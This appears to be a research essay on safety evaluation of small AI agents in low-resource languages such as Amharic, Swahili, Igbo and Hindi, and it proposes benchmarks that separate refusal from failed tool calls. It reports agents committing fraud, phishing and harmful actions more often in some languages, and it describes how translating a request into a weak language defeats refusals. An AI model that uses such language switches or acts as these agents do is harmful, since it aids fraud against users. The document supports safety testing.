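Nearly all of Africa's more than 2,000 languages are in the last group because they are missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences that several multilingual tests depend on. Researchers therefore have no common way to measure how well or how safely a model handles these languages.

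"Fully ready" means a language is a good candidate for a safety benchmark, not that models are safe or even competent in it. The small model Gemma 2 9B averaged 70.0% in English and 39.6% across 14 African languages on seven kinds of task. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0% in English and 67.0% in the African languages. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, while Russian makes up 13%.

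The shortage of text also affects the safety tests. Researchers usually start such a test by machine-translating an English one, as the joint exercise did for most of its languages. Azime and colleagues point out that tests based on poor machine translation can miss safety problems. They also found that GPT-4o often refused or answered in English when prompted in Sotho, Oromo, Tigrinya and several other African languages. Models that can't reliably reply in a language are doubtful judges of whether an agent behaved safely in it.

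People would therefore have to do more of the checking in the languages where a test has the fewest resources. In the joint exercise, two agents and 156 tasks produced 312 runs per language. For Telugu, two speakers corrected and checked the translations, then one labelled the runs and the other reviewed the labels. Swahili is one of the best-resourced African languages, but the Kenyan team still recommends investing in more annotators who are fluent in it.

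## What an English safety score says about a small model in another language

An agent that doesn't complete a harmful task may have refused it, or it may have tried and failed because a tool call broke. Many safety scores treat both results as harmless. The difference matters most for a small model in a language such as Amharic or Lao, where its tool calls often break, because a developer who later fixes the calls also makes the harmful ones work.

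### Attempts and successes

The share of harmful tasks that an agent completes is

completed harm = A × E

where A is the share of tasks it attempts and E is the share of those attempts that succeed. Refusals lower A, while invalid output, a wrong function or a language mismatch lowers E. The figures below are invented.

| | English | Another language | Same language, better tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
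| Harmful tasks attempted (A) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Attempts that succeed (E) | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| Completed harm (A × E) | 36% | 18% | 51% |

A test that counts only completed harm would rate this model twice as safe in the other language, although the model refuses less often in that language. Better tool use then nearly triples the harm without changing the refusals. Harm exceeds the English level when E is above 60%.

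The drop in refusals is realistic. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful chat requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 83.5% and 32.5%. The tests did not involve tools.

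The same Llama model completed 40.9% of the English tasks and 6.4% of the Amharic ones on the websites that Monjur and colleagues built. If the chat figures and these completion rates both applied to harmful web tasks, the model would complete 6.7% of those tasks in English (16.5% × 40.9%) and 4.3% in Amharic (67.5% × 6.4%). If it handled websites as well in Amharic as it does in Hindi (29.3%), the Amharic figure would be about 20%. These estimates are rough because they combine chat refusals averaged over several languages with success on harmless web tasks.

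### More calls but fewer usable answers

Nawal and colleagues measured both stages in one experiment. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that would help with it. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and whether its answer was then harmful. The table shows results for the three small models, first in English and then in Swahili. The last column is the product of the other two, and is approximate because some answers had no usable label.

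| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 98.0% | 40.0% → 10.8% | 25.7% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3% → 95.6% | 76.6% → 58.7% | 55.4% → 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 96.3% | 63.3% → 73.9% | 44.5% → 71.2% |

Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the invented model. In Swahili it almost always fetched the page, yet it produced less than half as much harm as in English. Llama 3.1 8B produced far more harm in Swahili than in English. Nobody could have predicted these opposite changes from the English scores.

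A model may fetch more pages for harmful requests in Igbo simply because it calls its only tool more often in that language, so the team also asked for harmless summaries of the same pages. On average, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters fetched the page for 97.2% of the harmless requests in English and 93.7% in Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 61.7% in English to 92.2% in Igbo, close to the Igbo rate for harmless ones.

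A model can still refuse after reading a page, so fetching one isn't quite an attempt at harm. For this reason, the team had a judge model sort the non-harmful answers. For the same four models, 70.1% of these answers were refusals and 23.8% were unusable in English, compared with 27.3% and 71.1% in Igbo. In a separate test without tools, the models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but no more than 48.4% of the requests in any of the four lowest-resource languages.

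Nobody checked the judge's sorting by hand, and some vague answers may have been deliberate. Translation matters too, since a strict check found that only 74% of the Igbo requests fully kept both their meaning and harmful intent. But when the team used only the best translations, the average rise in fetching across all ten models was still 23.3 points, down from 27.5.

### Whether refusals improve along with ability

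The invented example assumes that refusals stay the same while tool use improves. If a model learned to refuse harmful Igbo requests as it learned to understand them, the problem would need no separate fix.

There are two reasons to doubt that this happens automatically. Aziz and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a request, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, often very well. But harmful requests scored lower on this internal measure than in high-resource languages, and fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. The models therefore answered many harmful requests that their activations had distinguished from harmless ones.

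The other reason comes from the larger models in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Four closed models understood far more of the requests in lower-resource languages than the small models did. Yet they fetched pages for 70.9% of the harmful requests in those languages, compared with 39.1% in English, and their answers after fetching were also harmful more often. Their better understanding didn't lead them to refuse enough of these requests. The closed models differ from small ones in many ways, so these results don't predict how any particular small model will behave.

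The Canadian team in the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe similarly expects its two agents to become less safe in Farsi as their ability improves. The agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they couldn't operate the tools. In Telugu, the larger agent left 36% of the fraud tasks partly done, compared with 14% in English, and the smaller one left 22%, compared with 6%.

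Small agents can look harmless in this way even when the language doesn't change. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents on 684 moments in Chinese apps when the next action could do harm. AutoGLM 9B chose the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, almost as rarely as Claude Opus 4.6 (7.9%). But Claude chose the safe action in 57.9% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5%, AutoGLM took no relevant action; for example, it tapped elsewhere on the screen.

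The team also tested five larger models with the screenshots removed. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average because the models did nothing relevant 77.0% of the time, up from 35.3%. The drop in unsafe actions therefore doesn't show that the agents became safer.

### When failed calls make a model look less safe

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, depending on the scoring rules. In the joint exercise, an agent could pass because it was too weak to follow a prompt injection. But an agent failed if it started a harmful task and broke down halfway, or if it couldn't call the tools for a harmless but unclear or risky request.

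That last rule counts a broken call as unsafe. Another invented model handles 70% of unclear requests safely when its calls work. If 10% of its calls break in English and 40% in another language, it passes 63% of tasks in English and 42% in the other language. Broken calls account for the entire 21-point gap, even though it looks like worse judgement.

This seems to have happened to the smaller agent in English. By the Australian team's count, it passed 3 of the 25 unclear requests in English, compared with 12 in Chinese, mainly because its English tool calls failed or its output stopped midway. The size of the gap is uncertain because the teams labelled the English runs differently.

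Runs that nobody could judge have a similar effect. The report defines the pass rate as the number of passes divided by the "total number of tasks". It explicitly excludes runs marked "NA", which include technical failures, when calculating disagreement between people and judge models. Taken literally, the pass rate definition keeps those runs in the denominator, so they lower the rate just as unsafe runs do. The Korean figures suggest that not every team followed this rule.

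### Harm from harmless requests

An agent can also cause harm when the user's request is harmless. Hindi has single words for "one and a half" (डेढ़) and "two and a half" (ढाई). If a user asks an agent to send डेढ़ हज़ार (1,500) rupees and the model confuses the two words, it sends 2,500. Or a user might ask it to send a bank statement to प्रिया शर्मा (Priya Sharma) when the address book also contains a Priya Sarma. If the model drops the "h" when it writes the name in Latin script, the statement goes to the wrong person. Both calls satisfy the schema, and training the model to refuse harmful requests would not prevent either mistake.

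Such mistakes may cause more harm than bad intentions. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, 47.7% of 6,015 harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task, 25.4% from following an injected instruction, and 25.1% from carrying out a harmful request. Those shares depend on the mix of tasks, but misunderstandings should become more common in a language the model knows badly.

Li found the same kind of harm in restaurant orders in English. With the schema enforced, four models accepted an average of 35.8% of the orders that conflicted with an allergy the customer had mentioned. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted an order from a customer who wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries.

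For harmless requests, the rate of accidental harm is the share of calls that run multiplied by the share of those calls whose values do harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of a model's Hindi calls run and 10% of those do harm, for a total of 5%. If constrained decoding made every call run, the total could double to 10%. Teaching the model more Hindi might then cut both the harmful share and the total to 3%. Fixing the format can therefore make accidents more common, as Ray's valid-but-wrong outputs suggest, while better understanding makes them rarer. Enforcing the schema doesn't always increase harm, since it slightly reduced unsafe orders in Li's test.

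Developers can also catch some of these errors before the call runs. When a check fails on a field that affects safety, Li advises asking the customer instead of letting software correct the value. For payments and messages, the app could show the amount and recipient in the user's language and wait for approval. Ordinary software should generate that text, because if the model got the request wrong, its description of the call may be wrong too.

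### The case for testing in English first

Testing in English first saves a lot of money. The tests already exist, and if a model readily commits fraud in English, a developer can reject it without translating anything. The joint exercise had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools before anyone could start labelling.

The English result may also give a rough minimum for how often a model attempts harmful requests in other languages. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, the four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters fetched pages for harmful requests more often in every other language than in English, in all 24 comparisons. One exception from elsewhere is the smaller agent in the joint exercise, which did better in French than in English on all three kinds of task.

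Translation introduces errors, such as names in the task that no longer match those in the tools. It can also soften a harmful request so much that answering it is no longer a failure. Hofman and colleagues reduce the mismatches by translating only the user's side, which also makes a drop in the score easier to attribute to the language of the request. This is a good reason to keep the tools in English, but it doesn't justify testing only English requests.

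Some products translate each request into English before the agent reads it. The English score then describes the agent fairly well, but it doesn't measure the translator. If the translator makes one harmful request in ten sound harmless, and the agent refuses 90% of the others, the whole system refuses about 81% of harmful requests. When Hofman and colleagues added a translation step, attacks became less successful in Portuguese and more successful in Hebrew, so the step needs testing in each language.

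The main argument against relying on English is that models with similar scores can differ widely in other languages. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had a refusal rate of 94.5% in high-resource languages, and Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 85.6%. In low-resource languages, the rates fell to 70.3% and 28.8%, widening the gap from 9 points to 42. In Bonás and colleagues' tests with workplace requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful actions rose from almost zero in English to 40% in Hindi.

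Nawal and colleagues point out that people who don't speak the language can also exploit the gap by using a translation tool. For example, an English-speaking fraudster can send the request in Lao. A model is therefore only as safe against deliberate misuse as it is in its weakest language, while the risk of accidents depends on the languages its users speak.

Models can also act less safely when instructed in English. Tang and colleagues translated the instructions for their Chinese phone tasks into English and left the screens in Chinese. Safe actions became less common for all five models they tested, and unsafe actions became more common for four. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 20.5%. The translation itself may have caused some of this, but an English speaker with a Chinese phone would face the same mixture of languages.

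English tests are useful for rejecting bad models early and for finding faults in the test itself. They can't show that a small model is safe to use in Hindi or Amharic, and no fixed adjustment to the English score would fix this, because a model can score higher or lower in the other language. Agents also take different steps in different languages, so approval rules based on English runs need checking in the other language.

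### A test that separates refusal from failure

The most useful template for such a test comes from research on coding agents. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless one that needs the same work. For a Hindi assistant, the risky task might be to email every customer a link to a fake payment page, and the harmless one to email them the new opening hours. Both need the customer list and the email tool. If the agent can't do the harmless task, the fact that it sent no phishing emails is little evidence that it is safe.

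Feng and colleagues ran every task four times. They scored a risky task only if the agent had completed its risk-free counterpart all four times, and counted it as harmful if any of the four risky runs did harm. Running in Claude Code, Qwen3.5-4B met the condition for scoring on 51.9% of the tasks and did harm on 95.5% of those. If it did no harm on the other tasks, its rate across all tasks would be about 50%. The 95.5% is probably too high, because the team had used this same model to adjust the tasks until it usually took the harmful action.

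Software determined whether harm had occurred by checking files, databases and server logs. This is a large advantage in a language that judge models read badly, because a log shows who received an email regardless of the language the agent used.

The rule of four successes is too strict for a language the agent handles poorly. An agent that completes each twin 70% of the time would succeed four times in a row on only 24% of tasks, and those would mostly be the easy ones. It's better to report the success rate on the twins and compare languages on the same tasks. A failed twin is also ambiguous, as Feng and colleagues note, because the agent may have refused a harmless request.

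The harmful runs then need separate labels. The table shows what they might look like for the invented model from the start of this section, with 100 harmful tasks in each language.

| Outcome | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because the task is harmful | 55 | 20 |
| No attempt, for some other reason | 5 | 20 |
| Attempted, but the call failed | 4 | 42 |
| Attempted, and harm completed | 36 | 18 |

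The model looks safer in the other language when measured by completed harm, with 82 harmless results instead of 64, but much worse when measured by refusals, with 20 instead of 55. The second row also shows that completed harm could exceed 51%. It would reach 68% if better training turned those 20 cases into attempts and 85% of all attempts succeeded.

Labellers need clear rules for borderline cases. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only if the model objects to the action as harmful or forbidden. A reply such as "I have no access to email" belongs in the second row. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm marks a run as refused if a refusal appears anywhere in it, even after several tool calls. An agent that sends phishing emails and then objects should instead count as having completed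 the harm.

Two additions would help explain the results. One is the question that Nawal and colleagues asked without tools, which shows whether the model understood the request. The other is a simulated tool that accepts a name in either script, which shows how much harm the agent would do if a developer fixed its language mismatches. The Hindi team in the joint exercise suggested looser matching of this kind.

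Testing for accidental harm requires separate tasks, in which the request is harmless but a wrong guess causes damage. *AgentCanary* (2026) builds such tasks from unclear targets, outdated information, time pressure and actions that can't be undone. Versions for other languages should include similar names, spoken numbers and local ways of giving dates. An agent shouldn't earn credit by refusing everything. *SABER* gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear safe way to do the task.

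A hundred harmful tasks per language would be enough to detect a large difference. If a model attempts 40% of them in English and 60% in another language, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is 20 ± 14 points. Using the same tasks in both languages will usually narrow the interval. Detecting a gap of 5 points would require far more tasks.

The developer should repeat the test after any change that makes calls more likely to succeed, such as a new parser, constrained decoding, a translation step or training on tool calls. If the success rate on the harmless twins jumps, the old safety results are out of date. The second round takes much less work because the translated tasks and software checks already exist, and a speaker of the language only has to label the new refusals and attempts.
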